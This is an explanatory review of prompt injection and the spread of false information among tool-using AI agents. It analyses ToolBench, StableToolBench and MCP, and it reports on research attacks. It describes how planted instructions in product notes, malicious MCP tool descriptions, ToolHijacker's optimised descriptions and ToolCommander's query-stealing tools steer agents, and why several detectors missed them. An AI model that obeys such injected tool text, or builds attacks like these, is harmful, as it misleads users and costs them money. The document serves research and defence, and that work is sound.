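# Prompt injection and the spread of false beliefs among tool-using AI agents: what ToolBench and other tests show

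## How agents use tools and pass results to one another

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action such as a web search or a database query and reading the result before it chooses again. Prompt injection is an attack on agents and simpler chatbots in which someone inserts their own instructions into the text the model reads. Agents are especially exposed to it because they read so much text that their users didn't write, such as web pages, emails, the output of other companies' software, and messages from other agents. When several agents share a task, whatever one concludes from a bad source is passed to the next, which uses it in its own work. Researchers have studied these problems with attacks built on ToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, and with separate experiments on groups of agents.

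### The tool-use loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To look up a price or send an email, it needs a tool, an outside program that other software runs for it. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the application around it carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation.

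Suppose a developer gives an agent access to a price service by supplying a tool description. In the format set out in OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the description includes a name (say, get_offers), a brief explanation of when and how to use the tool, and a list of parameters, here the product and the quantity. When a user asks for prices on forty laptops, the application sends the request and the description to the model. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a model calls a tool when the request matches the tool's described capability and the answer isn't already in its context. This request matches, so the model responds with a call to get_offers, with "laptop" and "40" filled in. The application runs the query and gets back a tool result, perhaps a short table of suppliers and prices. It then resends the description and the user's request, along with the model's tool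 call and the new result. The model either writes its answer or makes another call, and the process repeats until it responds without calling a tool.

The model receives the tool's description and result but never the program behind it, so an agent can't see where the price service got a figure without calling another tool. OpenAI inserts tool definitions, including their descriptions, into the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Text written by the tool's maker therefore appears alongside the developer's own instructions.

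All of this makes up the model's context, the input it uses to produce its next output. This is usually text, though some tools return images or files. Applications label which parts are the user's request and which are tool results, and training can teach a model to give those labels weight, but the labels are themselves just part of the input. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model draws no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything so far.

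David C compares prompt injection to a similar problem in databases. An attacker could type a command into a web form's name field, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the field's contents as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, and he thinks it's quite possible that nobody will.

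### Three agents and an order for laptops

Suppose a company uses three agents to buy forty laptops. A researcher agent queries a price service, an analyst agent compares the offers, and a purchasing agent places the order. The service returns three offers for equivalent machines: Alder at $820 each, Birch at $790 and Cedar at $845.

The researcher has the most information. Its context holds the company's request, the tool description and the full result from the price service, including any product notes the suppliers attached. It sends the analyst a short message with three names and three prices. The analyst sees only that message and its own instructions. It writes that Birch is cheapest and recommends buying there. The purchasing agent reads the recommendation and its justification, then calls an ordering tool. It has the least evidence of the three agents when it places the order, because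 it is two steps removed from the price service, the only outside source they have used.

This arrangement is deliberately strict, but researchers do use it. In the sequential networks of *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a study of how bias injected into one agent affects a group, each agent sees only the current decision and justification of the agent immediately before it. In other systems, agents see more. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of cascading errors, models agent software as a process that repeatedly picks an agent to act, gives it some view of the context, and appends its output to a shared state that later agents may be able to read. There, the purchasing agent could have the researcher's original table in its context, though it might not check it. Two experiments with agents described as a "chain" can therefore differ a good deal in what information the last agent had, and this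 difference may matter when their results disagree.

### A planted instruction, a false price and an honest mistake

The company could also end up wrongly buying its forty laptops from Cedar. Cedar's real price is still $845, so the company would pay $2,200 more than it would have paid Birch. This could happen in at least three quite different ways.

Cedar could add a passage to its product notes instructing any AI system that reads them to recommend Cedar and leave out its competitors. Every price in the result would still be correct. But if the researcher agent treats the passage as an order instead of as part of a supplier's listing, it passes on a recommendation that its user never wanted.

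The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the system's primary user types in instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, a third party alters something the model will later read, such as a web page, a document or a tool result, and the user is often the victim. Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* after seeing examples by Riley Goodside. However, McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) write in *Prompt Injection 2.0* that their company, Preamble, had already discovered the attack in May 2022 and reported it to OpenAI.

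Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and tested it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat's sidebar could read whatever page the user had open, and the researchers found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. Those systems are old now, but every tool-using agent still takes in outside text in the same context as the user's request, which is what made the attack possible.

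The false price attack needs no injected instruction. Somebody tampers with the price service, or the data behind it, so that it returns a well-formed result giving Cedar's price as $745. The researcher reports it faithfully, the analyst correctly identifies the lowest of three numbers, and the purchasing agent orders as recommended. NIST counts a closely related attack, poisoning the document collection from which a system retrieves its answers, as a technique of indirect prompt injection, so not everyone separates false data from injected instructions. The distinction matters for defence because an agent that ignored every instruction in every tool result would be safe from Cedar's product notes but completely exposed to its false price.

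A mistake can produce the same number without an attacker. The service might still list a promotional price that expired last week, or the researcher agent might have miscopied the correct price of $845 as $745. Such errors can also spread between agents. Greshake and colleagues mention an early incident in which search chatbots cited one another's misinformation without any adversarial prompting.

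The false price and the honest mistake both reach the analyst as "Cedar, $745", which is a large part of why they are hard to tell apart. Even the planted instruction can reach the analyst as an ordinary false claim. The researcher may obey the product notes and report only that Cedar has the best offer, without passing on the instruction itself, so a filter that scans the message for suspicious commands will find none.

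We can say that the analyst now has a false belief about Cedar, as long as the phrase refers only to what an agent says and does, not to its inner states. An agent has a false belief when it asserts something untrue or relies on it in its answer or action. An analyst that writes "Cedar costs $745" has one, and so does a purchasing agent that orders from Cedar because of that price. If the analyst instead writes that the service lists Cedar at $745, that this is oddly low, and that someone should check before ordering, it has repeated the number without accepting it. An attack can also work without making an agent say anything false about the price. For example, the agent may report Cedar's true price but recommend Cedar anyway because of an instruction in the product notes. Experiments that count obeyed instructions therefore measure something different from experiments that count wrong answers.

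### Who passes messages to whom

The pattern of links between agents is the system's topology. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how agents leak one another's private data, represents it as a directed graph, with an arrow from agent *j* to agent *i* whenever *i* observes *j*'s output. The laptop purchase has two arrows, from researcher to analyst and from analyst to purchasing agent, so its topology is a chain. Each agent passes its mistakes to the next, and the last agent makes the decision.

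In a tree, agents at the bottom answer first and agents higher up combine what they receive. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) uses a tree of fifteen agents, with eight at the bottom, then four, then two, then one at the top. A tree is one kind of converging graph, which is any arrangement where one agent receives the outputs of several others. In a tree, each agent's output has only one route upwards, but in other converging graphs it can reach the same agent by several routes. For example, if the researcher reports to two analysts who both advise the purchasing agent, the purchasing agent will read two recommendations for Cedar at $745 that seem to confirm each other independently but come from the same query.

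In a fully connected group, every agent sees every other agent's output. Typically each agent first answers alone, then receives all the other answers and may revise its own, as in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*. A chain of *n* agents has *n* − 1 one-way links (4 for five agents), while a fully connected group has *n*(*n* − 1) (20 for five agents). More links let a false statement reach more agents directly, but they also give each agent more chances to read a correct answer that contradicts the false one. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

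The rule for the final decision also matters, and it often changes with the topology. In *Corrupting Ties*, the fully connected group decides by majority vote, while the chain uses the last agent's answer, so comparing the two networks also compares their decision rules. One corrupted agent at the end of the chain controls the outcome, but in a vote among five it would have to win over two others.

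Commercial and open-source frameworks for building agents tend to resemble one of these patterns or a star, in which a central coordinator exchanges messages with all the other agents. *From Spark to Fire* classes MetaGPT and LangChain as chains, and LangGraph and CrewAI as stars. Terminology varies, and *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) cites another common grouping into layered, centralised, decentralised and shared-message-pool systems. These categories do not correspond one-to-one with those above.

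### The Model Context Protocol

In the example, the company's developer wrote the description of the price tool, but increasingly someone else writes these descriptions. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Its maintainers released the current version on 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. Downloads don't measure how many agents are in use, but AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft have all built the protocol into their own products.

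Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent. It can contain several clients, each of which communicates with a server. A server is a program that offers tools, and a price-comparison company might run one. The client asks the server for a list of its tools and receives their names, descriptions and parameters. The model picks a tool, the client sends the call, the server returns the result, and the client passes it to the model. This is the same loop as before, except that an unknown third party may now supply both the tool's description and its result.

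Tool results can also carry the state of a task. The current version of the Model Context Protocol keeps no session between calls, so a server that keeps track of a shopping basket gives the model an identifier, and the model must include it in each later call. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the identifier as an ordinary string in a tool result.

An outside server can cause any of the three failures. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a malicious MCP server that hides instructions in its tool descriptions and that the agent cannot distinguish from a legitimate provider. These instructions can reach the model before it calls any tool, because it must read the descriptions to choose one.

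The Model Context Protocol specification partly addresses this problem. It requires client software to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model, and that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. A server may publish a schema for its results, such as a rule that the price field must hold a number, and the client can then check each result against it. But a price of $745 will pass this check even if it is wrong, because it is a number. A person asked to approve the order of forty laptops from Cedar is little more likely to catch the error if the confirmation screen shows only the price that the agents already have.

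## What ToolBench measures

Researchers use ToolBench, a collection of real web services and tasks that need them, to train and test language models on tool use. Its scores measure how often a model finds useful calls, makes them correctly and turns the results into an answer, but not how often that answer is true. An agent that relied on Cedar's false price of $745 could still pass, because its answer would look complete.

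### Building tasks from an API marketplace

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) took their tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers publish web services for other programs to use. Each tool offers one or more APIs, which here means the kinds of request it accepts. A video tool, for instance, might have one API for searching and another for looking up a single video. The researchers gathered 10,853 tools and dropped those that didn't work, responded too slowly or returned junk such as raw HTML. That left 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs, in 49 categories such as finance, sports and weather. The documentation also came from the marketplace, so a model in ToolBench reads descriptions written by strangers, much as it would with an outside MCP server.

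ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) then wrote the tasks. The researchers gave it the documentation for a few APIs and three examples by human experts, and asked for user requests that would need those APIs. The requests fall into three groups:

- I1 requests use the APIs of a single tool (87,413 requests).
- I2 requests combine tools from the same category (84,815).
- I3 requests combine tools from the same "collection", RapidAPI's finer grouping of services with similar functions or goals (25,251).

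For I2 and I3, the researchers sampled two to five tools at a time, with at most three APIs from each.

The tools came first and ChatGPT then invented requests that would need them, so some of the requests are strange. In one example from the researchers' prompt, a user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and asks for cat facts, NBA news and a hotel in Houston for the party. The researchers also told ChatGPT to make up details, such as addresses and company names, wherever an API needed them. As a result, a request can refer to something that doesn't exist, which causes problems in scoring.

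ChatGPT also produced the worked solutions. At each step it wrote down its reasoning, picked an API, filled in the parameters and received the real response. It could end with a final answer or give up. ReACT, the usual way to run the tool-use loop, follows a single path. Qin and colleagues found that after one bad call, the model could get stuck and might keep calling an API wrongly or start calling APIs that didn't exist.

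Their alternative was a depth-first search. The model follows one branch while it looks promising. If it gives up on that branch, the software returns to an earlier step, shows the model what it has already tried there and prompts it to try something different. The search stops at the first branch that produces an answer. With ChatGPT, this raised the average pass rate from 35.3% to 63.8%. Some of that gain could have come from making more attempts, so the researchers also reran ReACT until it had cost as much as the search, and its pass rate reached 44.5%.

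The ToolBench researchers kept only the 126,486 solutions that passed and fine-tuned Meta's small LLaMA-2 7B model on them to make ToolLLaMA. The test has 1,100 tasks. In the main version, each model receives the APIs that ChatGPT was given when it wrote the task, so it doesn't have to search the full library of 16,464.

The name causes some confusion because Xu and colleagues released an unrelated ToolBench, with 8 tools and 232 APIs, in the same year. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) also introduced ToolBench-X, which tests how agents cope with unreliable tools.

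### The rules for passing

ToolBench has no answer key. Qin and colleagues considered one infeasible because the live services change over time and a model can solve the same task in endlessly many ways. Instead, they built ToolEval, an automatic evaluator in which ChatGPT judges each attempt against written rules.

The judge first decides whether the task is solvable. A task is solvable if, for example, at least one tool could help with it, and unsolvable if every API is irrelevant or the request contains invalid information, such as a bad email address. The verdict then depends on how the agent finished.

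| Task | How the agent finished | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Gave an answer that completely resolves the request | Pass |
| Solvable | Gave an incomplete answer or a refusal, although the tools had returned valid information | Fail |
| Solvable | Gave an incomplete answer or a refusal after trying all the APIs and getting no valid information | Pass |
| Solvable | Gave an answer that the judge can't classify | Unsure |
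| Solvable | Gave up after trying all the APIs extensively and getting nothing helpful | Pass |
| Solvable | Gave up after only a few calls, or after getting valid information | Fail |
| Unsolvable | Gave an answer that resolves the request after all | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Refused or gave up | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Invented an answer and claimed success | Fail |

ChatGPT judges each attempt at least four times and the majority verdict stands. The pass rate is the share of tasks that pass.

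As written, these rules penalise one kind of falsehood. An agent passes if it finds every service down and admits it, and fails if it makes up a success message for an impossible task. Both rules concern what the agent itself makes up, and nothing in the table covers a tool that returns valid-looking but wrong information.

ToolEval's other measure, the win rate, compares two attempts at the same task. An attempt that passed beats one that failed. If both passed or both failed, ChatGPT chooses between them on six criteria: how much of the needed information the answer contains, its factuality, how well it explains any failure, how many milestones the agent reached, how many potentially useful APIs it tried, and how few redundant calls it made. Qin and colleagues define factuality as whether the answer accurately describes what the agent did and what failed in the end. An agent that writes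 "I queried the price service and Cedar was cheapest at $745" can meet this definition even if the price the service returned was false.

To check ChatGPT's judgments, the researchers had experts label attempts at 300 test tasks per method. ChatGPT agreed with them on 87.1% of pass verdicts and 80.3% of comparisons. The experts often disagreed about which of two solutions was better. Some preferred a quick answer from a few calls, while others preferred an agent that tried everything to cross-check. Cross-checking might expose a false price, but whether it counts in an agent's favor under ToolEval depends partly on the evaluator's taste.

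In the 2023 results, GPT-4 with depth-first search had the highest average pass rate, at 71.1%. ToolLLaMA followed with 66.7% and ChatGPT with 64.8%, while Claude 2 had only 22.6%. All of these models are now long out of date.

### How 17 solved answers became a 50.5% pass rate

Within months, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran four of the original set-ups on one group of I1 tasks for *StableToolBench*, and all four scored lower than before. ChatGPT fell from 41.5% to 35.2% with ReACT and only from 54.5% to 53.2% with depth-first search. (The paper gives the ReACT drop as 32.5%, but these scores give a relative drop of about 15%.) ToolLLaMA fell further, from 25% to 15% with ReACT and from 57% to 34% with depth-first search.

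One likely cause was the tools. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a call to each of the 16,464 APIs, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Another 6.4% failed for lack of authorisation, and 49.2% failed in other ways. More than half of those other failures (4,247 of 8,095) were parsing errors caused by the benchmark's own processing of the API documentation, which Guo and colleagues have since fixed. The remaining failures, including the authorisation errors, still make up about 30% of all calls, a high rate for a benchmark that is supposed to give repeatable results.

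The scoring had a bigger problem. Guo and colleagues ran ChatGPT three times with each method on the same 200 tasks and recorded what the judge, also a GPT-3.5 model, decided about the tasks and the answers separately. (They call the single-path method chain-of-thought.)

| Run | Tasks called solvable | Tasks called unsolvable | Tasks unsure | Answers called solved | Answers unsure | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
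| Single path, 1 | 168 | 23 | 9 | 19 | 11 | 33.0% |
| Single path, 2 | 165 | 29 | 6 | 16 | 10 | 31.5% |
| Single path, 3 | 151 | 40 | 9 | 20 | 13 | 37.5% |
| Depth-first, 1 | 116 | 68 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 50.5% |
| Depth-first, 2 | 122 | 59 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 46.5% |
| Depth-first, 3 | 132 | 54 | 14 | 22 | 21 | 55.0% |

In the first depth-first run, the judge decided that only 17 of the 200 answers solved their task, yet the pass rate was 50.5%, or 101 passes. According to Guo and colleagues, the calculation counts every task that the judge calls unsolvable as a pass, whatever the agent answered. Those tasks account for 68 of the passes, and solved answers account for at most 17 more. The other 16 or more must have come from cases where the judge was unsure, which the calculation settles at random.

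About two thirds of the passes in this run came from tasks the judge had labelled unsolvable. If Guo and colleagues describe the calculation correctly, it left out a rule that Qin and colleagues had published, under which an agent fails if it invents an answer to an unsolvable task.

Their account doesn't quite fit their own table. In the first single-path run, the unsolvable tasks, unsure tasks, solved answers and unsure answers add up to 62, so there could be at most 62 passes, but a pass rate of 33.0% means 66. In the second run, the maximum is 61 and the table implies 63. The difference is too small to affect the main point, and it may arise because the original rules also pass some failed attempts at solvable tasks, such as giving up after trying every API.

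The table also gives reason to doubt how much the depth-first search helped. Averaged over three runs, it beat the single path by almost 17 percentage points (50.7% against 34.0%), but it produced only about one more solved answer per 200 tasks. The judge also called about 30 more tasks unsolvable, which accounts for nearly 15 of those points. The tasks were identical, so their solvability can't have depended on how the agent searched. These pass rates are therefore poor evidence for the search, though it may still be a real improvement, since it also came out ahead under the stricter scoring that Guo and colleagues later built.

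They also compared several judges with human labels. GPT-3.5 was right about whether a task was solvable 65% of the time, about whether an answer solved it 68% of the time, and about which of two attempts was better 56% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo scored 80%, 74% and 78%. The samples were small, with 100 questions on solvability and 50 on each of the others. Still, the scores are well below the 87.1% agreement in the original paper, and GPT-3.5's 56% on choosing between two attempts isn't much better than guessing.

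### Stable tools that need not be accurate

Guo and colleagues rebuilt the test as StableToolBench, which returns a response to every API call. The software first looks for the same call in a cache of about 165,000 stored responses. If it finds nothing, it tries the real service. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo reads the API's documentation and up to five real examples from the cache, then writes a plausible response. The system saves the response, real or simulated, for reuse. When Guo and colleagues disabled half of the working tools to test this system, the scores barely changed.

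StableToolBench kept 765 of ToolBench's 1,100 test tasks after three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2) voted on which were solvable. It also replaced the previous judge with GPT-4 Turbo and introduced a new score, the solvable pass rate, which depends only on whether the answer solves the task.

The paper states that solved, unsolved and unsure answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0 points respectively, and the project page for *StableToolBench* repeats this order. This is almost certainly a slip, with the half point meant for unsure answers, because the stated order would make some scores implausible. THUNLP-MT's *StableToolBench* (2024), the project's code repository, lists a later score of 18.6% for ToolLLaMA on the I3 tasks. If unsolved answers earned half a point, at most 37.2% of answers could be solved or unsolved, so at least 62.8% would have to be unsure. In the six runs above, the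 judge was unsure about only 5% to 10.5% of answers.

On the new scale, GPT-3.5 averaged 46.6% with a single path and 63.0% with depth-first search. GPT-4 averaged 48.2% and 58.5%. ToolLLaMA initially scored 33.9% and 46.6%, but in September 2024 THUNLP-MT reported faults in the code that ran it and raised its scores to 48.2% and 54.6%. The same faults may have contributed to ToolLLaMA's steep fall in the earlier rerun, in which case the decay of the tools explains less of the fall.

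The simulator is the part of StableToolBench most relevant to false information, because its responses don't have to be accurate. Guo and colleagues explain that if a task asks for today's weather, the simulator needs to give only a reasonable temperature, not the real one. This is sensible for testing whether a model can use a weather service, but it means that some tool results are well-formed and untrue, and an agent does well by believing them. Three people who compared real and simulated responses from 70 APIs couldn't reliably tell them apart, and Guo and colleagues count this as a success.

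*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) found a significant gap between what models prompted to imitate APIs produce and what real APIs return. Its alternative, MirrorAPI, is a simulator trained on real requests and responses from more than 7,000 APIs. This training makes the simulated tools behave more like real ones, but MirrorAPI still generates its responses instead of looking anything up.

### Scoring an answer built on a false price

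Suppose the laptop purchase were a ToolBench task. The user asks which supplier is cheapest for forty laptops and what the order would cost. The agent calls the price service, which returns the false price for Cedar and real prices for the other suppliers. The agent answers in clear prose, with correct arithmetic, that Cedar is cheapest and that forty laptops will cost $29,800.

The answer passes under ToolEval's rules because the task is solvable, the tool returned what looks like valid information, and the answer completely resolves the request. The real bill from Cedar would be $33,800. The judge could catch an agent that misquoted its tool result, provided the judge saw that result, but it has no independent record of Cedar's price to check the result against.

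A more careful agent could do worse. Suppose it reports that Cedar's price looks oddly low and won't recommend a supplier until someone has confirmed it. The tool's information is valid as far as the judge can tell, and the answer doesn't completely resolve the request, so under the rules it should be marked as a fail. An agent that looks for a second price service would do better, because it could still give a full answer and the win rate rewards trying more useful APIs. But the ToolBench tasks don't guarantee that a second source exists.

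The repository's newer evaluator uses even less information. THUNLP-MT explains that its "final answer correctness" score is based only on the user's query and the final answer. The evaluator can detect an incomplete or implausible answer, but it couldn't detect that the agent had miscopied $845 as $745, because it isn't given the tool result.

None of this is a flaw in ToolBench as a test of tool use, since it wasn't designed to measure resistance to deception. It has no attacker, and its standard set-up has no second agent that could receive a false statement and repeat it. Other researchers have added attackers by planting instructions in its tool library, and separate benchmarks falsify tool results. No study appears to have used ToolBench to measure how false beliefs spread through a group of agents, so a high pass rate is no evidence either way about that risk.

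### Splitting a ToolBench task among three models

In *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) built α-UMi, a system that divides ToolBench tasks among a planner, a caller and a summarizer. Each is a separately fine-tuned copy of LLaMA-2, with either 7 or 13 billion parameters. They reasoned that a small model might do one of these jobs well even if it struggled to do all three.

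At each step, the planner reads the user's request and the record of the steps so far, writes a short rationale, and decides whether to activate the caller, activate the summarizer or give up. The caller reads the request, the record and the planner's rationale, and writes a tool call. The tool's response goes into the record, and the planner takes another turn. Once the planner decides it has enough information, the summarizer reads the record and the last rationale and writes the answer for the user.

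α-UMi counts as a multi-agent system here because one model acts on what another has written, although Shen and colleagues describe it as a single agent made of three models. All three models can read the original tool results, whereas the analyst in the laptop chain saw only the researcher's short message.

That openness would help if one model misquoted a result, since the next could check the original, but it wouldn't help if the original price were false. If the service wrongly returned Cedar at $745, the figure would enter the shared record. The planner would read it there and decide that the task was ready to summarize, and the summarizer would repeat it. Three models would have handled the number, but none would have had a second source for it.

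Shen and colleagues didn't test anything like this, but they did show that the system can recover from a tool that visibly fails. In one of their examples, a video search API is broken, so the planner instructs the caller to try another, and the task succeeds. A broken API produces an error message, which a false price doesn't.

On the ordinary test with depth-first search, the smaller version of α-UMi had an average pass rate of 70.9% and the larger one 72.2%, close to GPT-4's 71.1%. The smaller version beat ToolLLaMA by about 4 points. The paper reports a lead of 10.2 points because it misprints ToolLLaMA's average as 60.7%, when the six scores behind it average 66.7%. The other models' scores are also identical to those in the original 2023 paper, so the comparison may mix runs from before and after the services changed.

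Because API breakdowns made live comparisons unfair, Shen and colleagues also compared each of α-UMi's steps with ChatGPT's recorded solutions. Splitting the work among several models reduced calls to non-existent APIs. On tools seen in training, the smaller α-UMi made such calls 0.57% of the time, compared with 2.32% for a single model of the same size. But this comparison measured agreement with ChatGPT, so if ChatGPT had accepted a wrong tool result, α-UMi would have scored well for accepting it too.

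### ToolBench scores in 2025 and 2026

ToolBench is still used both as training data and as a test. In *Divide-Then-Aggregate*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned its solutions into 21,342 examples of a model making several tool calls at once, and trained Llama models on them. On StableToolBench, their version of Llama 2 7B had a solvable pass rate of 66.1%, about level with GPT-3.5 using depth-first search (66.7%) and below GPT-4 Turbo (70.3%).

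In *ToolGate*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, though these too have since been superseded. The paper's software, also called ToolGate, sits between the model and its tools and checks each call before it runs and each result before the model can rely on it. With ToolGate, GPT-5.2 passed 85.5% of the single-tool tasks and 93.0% and 91.8% of the tasks in the two multi-tool groups. The corresponding figures were 83.0%, 91.3% and 90.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 72.0%, 85.5% and 85.3% for the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2.

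The results for OpenAI's larger models with the same depth-first search suggest that comparing these scores with the older ones is not a reliable way to measure progress.

| Source | Model | Version of the test | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | GPT-4 | ToolBench with live APIs | 71.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 | StableToolBench | 58.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | StableToolBench | 70.3% |
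| THUNLP-MT | GPT-4o | StableToolBench with MirrorAPI | 31–32% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | ToolBench | 69.7% (mean of three groups) |

GPT-5.2 is far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, but it scores slightly lower on this measure. GPT-4o, which came between them, scores less than half as high as either. These differences probably come more from the judge, the state of the tools and the choice of tasks than from the models. Even with the same set-up, GPT-4o scores about 45% on the repository's measure of final answer correctness. A ToolBench pass rate is therefore only useful for comparing systems run under the same conditions, as Liu and colleagues did when they found that GPT-5.2 did much better with ToolGate than without it.

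The ToolGate paper also reports results on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that connects models to live MCP servers. Some of its evaluators look up the correct answer in real-time sources, an independent check that ToolBench lacks. GPT-5.2 with ToolGate succeeded on 90.0% of the financial analysis tasks, 45.5% of the repository management tasks and 35.5% of the location navigation tasks. These tasks differ from ToolBench's and may be harder, so the difference in scores doesn't show how many ToolBench passes were false. It does show that a model can pass nine in ten multi-tool tasks on ToolBench and still fail most tasks in some other tests of tool use.

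ToolGate keeps a record of trusted facts and admits a tool result only after checking it against a "postcondition". On MCP-Universe, 6.3% of all tool calls returned an empty result, sometimes with a code that signalled success, and ToolGate rejected these results. But in Liu and colleagues' worked examples, the checks cover the form of a result, not whether it is true. ToolGate rejects one weather service's report that New York is 72 degrees and sunny because it lacks a humidity field, but accepts a second service's report of the same temperature and conditions with the humidity included. A similar postcondition for the price service would accept Cedar's false price, and ToolGate would then add it to its trusted facts.

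## Tests that plant instructions in tool descriptions and tool results

An outsider can influence a tool-using agent by publishing a tool or by planting text in what a legitimate tool returns. Researchers have used ToolBench's library to study the first route and other benchmarks to study the second. Reported attack success rates, the share of trials in which the attacker's chosen outcome occurs, range from zero to nearly 100%. Much of that variation comes from which model is tested, what the attacker knows and how many attempts they get.

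### How a malicious tool gets chosen

An agent with thousands of tools can't read every description, so the software around it usually narrows them down first. In the retrieval stage, a small model turns the user's request and each tool description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software keeps the few descriptions whose numbers are closest to the request's, often five. In the selection stage, the agent's own model reads those descriptions and picks a tool.

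Suppose Cedar publishes its own price-comparison tool. For an agent to use it, the tool's description must be similar enough to a request for laptop prices to be retrieved, and the model must then choose it over the four tools listed with it.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that joins two passages into one tool description, the first written to get the tool retrieved and the second to get it selected. The attacker can't see the real retriever, model, tool library or user requests, so they refine the description using stand-ins. In one version, a language model repeatedly rewrites the selection passage, and the attacker keeps the drafts that most often get the tool selected. The other version uses the internals of open models to change individual tokens.

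The attack works best with both passages. In a test of the rewriting version on one task, the retrieval passage alone always got the tool into the top five, but GPT-4o chose it only 5% of the time. With the selection passage alone, the tool reached the top five 65% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 63% of the time. With both, GPT-4o chose it 99% of the time.

That task and the 96.43% success rate that the paper highlights both came from MetaTool, a benchmark with a far smaller tool library than ToolBench. The main experiment used seven tasks from each benchmark, 100 phrasings of each task and a single malicious tool.

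| Measure | MetaTool, rewriting | MetaTool, token changes | ToolBench, rewriting | ToolBench, token changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tools in the library | 199 | 199 | 9,650 | 9,650 |
| Malicious tool reached the top five | 100% | 100% | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o chose it | 96.4% | 91.9% | 85.1% | 84.4% |
| Average over eight models | 94.2% | 93.8% | 84.1% | 88.8% |

The eight models were four versions of Llama, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, all now much less capable than the newest leading models. On ToolBench, the rates ranged from 70% for Claude 3 Haiku to 96.3% for Llama 3.3 70B.

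A simpler attack, in which the description orders the model to pick the tool, worked on GPT-4o in 27% of ToolBench trials. Shi and colleagues attribute such low rates to retrieval, since an order to the model doesn't resemble a user's request. But PoisonedRAG, an older attack on document retrieval that they adapted for comparison, reached 80% on ToolBench, so ToolHijacker's advantage there is modest. Its advantage was much larger on MetaTool, where PoisonedRAG reached 37%.

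### What the detectors missed

Shi and colleagues tried three detectors on the malicious descriptions. Known-answer detection gives a model a simple instruction, such as repeating a phrase, followed by the suspect text, and flags the text if the model fails to follow the instruction. Perplexity detection measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, on the theory that tampered text is harder to predict. The windowed version does the same for short stretches, so that the normal text around an odd phrase doesn't mask it.

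The paper reports the misses as percentages, but each one rests on only seven malicious descriptions, one per task.

| Detector | MetaTool, rewriting | MetaTool, token changes | ToolBench, rewriting | ToolBench, token changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer | missed 7 of 7 | missed 7 of 7 | missed 7 of 7 | missed 7 of 7 |
| Perplexity | missed 7 of 7 | missed 7 of 7 | missed 7 of 7 | missed 6 of 7 |
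| Windowed perplexity | missed 6 of 7 | missed 4 of 7 | missed 7 of 7 | missed 5 of 7 |

The best detector caught 6 of the 28 descriptions. On ToolBench it caught 2 of 14 and also flagged about 3% of the benign tools, or nearly 290 false alarms. Seven descriptions per cell is too few to rank the detectors. Known-answer detection failed because the malicious descriptions read like accounts of what the tool does, with no obvious off-topic command to distract the model from the detector's test instruction.

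Two models fine-tuned to ignore instructions in data, StruQ and SecAlign, did little better and still chose the malicious tool in 87% to 95% of the ToolBench trials. An agent has to use tool descriptions to choose a tool, so it's hard to train a model to ignore an attack that consists mostly of a persuasive description.

### Attacks after the call, persuasive wording and crowding out

ToolHijacker's trials end when the model selects a tool. *From Allies to Adversaries* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests what a tool can do after the agent calls it. Its attack, ToolCommander, starts with tools that take the user's query as a parameter, so any agent that calls one sends the query to the attacker. The attacker then uses the stolen queries to tailor a second set of tools. These return results that steer the agent towards a tool the attacker wants to promote, or that falsely report other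 tools as broken.

All of the data came from ToolBench and was limited to queries about YouTube, email and stocks. The headline figure, 91.67% of queries stolen, is for GPT-4o mini on stock queries with a general-purpose retriever. With ToolBench's own retriever, the rate was 42% to 56% for GPT-4o mini, 24% to 51% for Llama 3 8B and 14% to 24% for Qwen2 7B.

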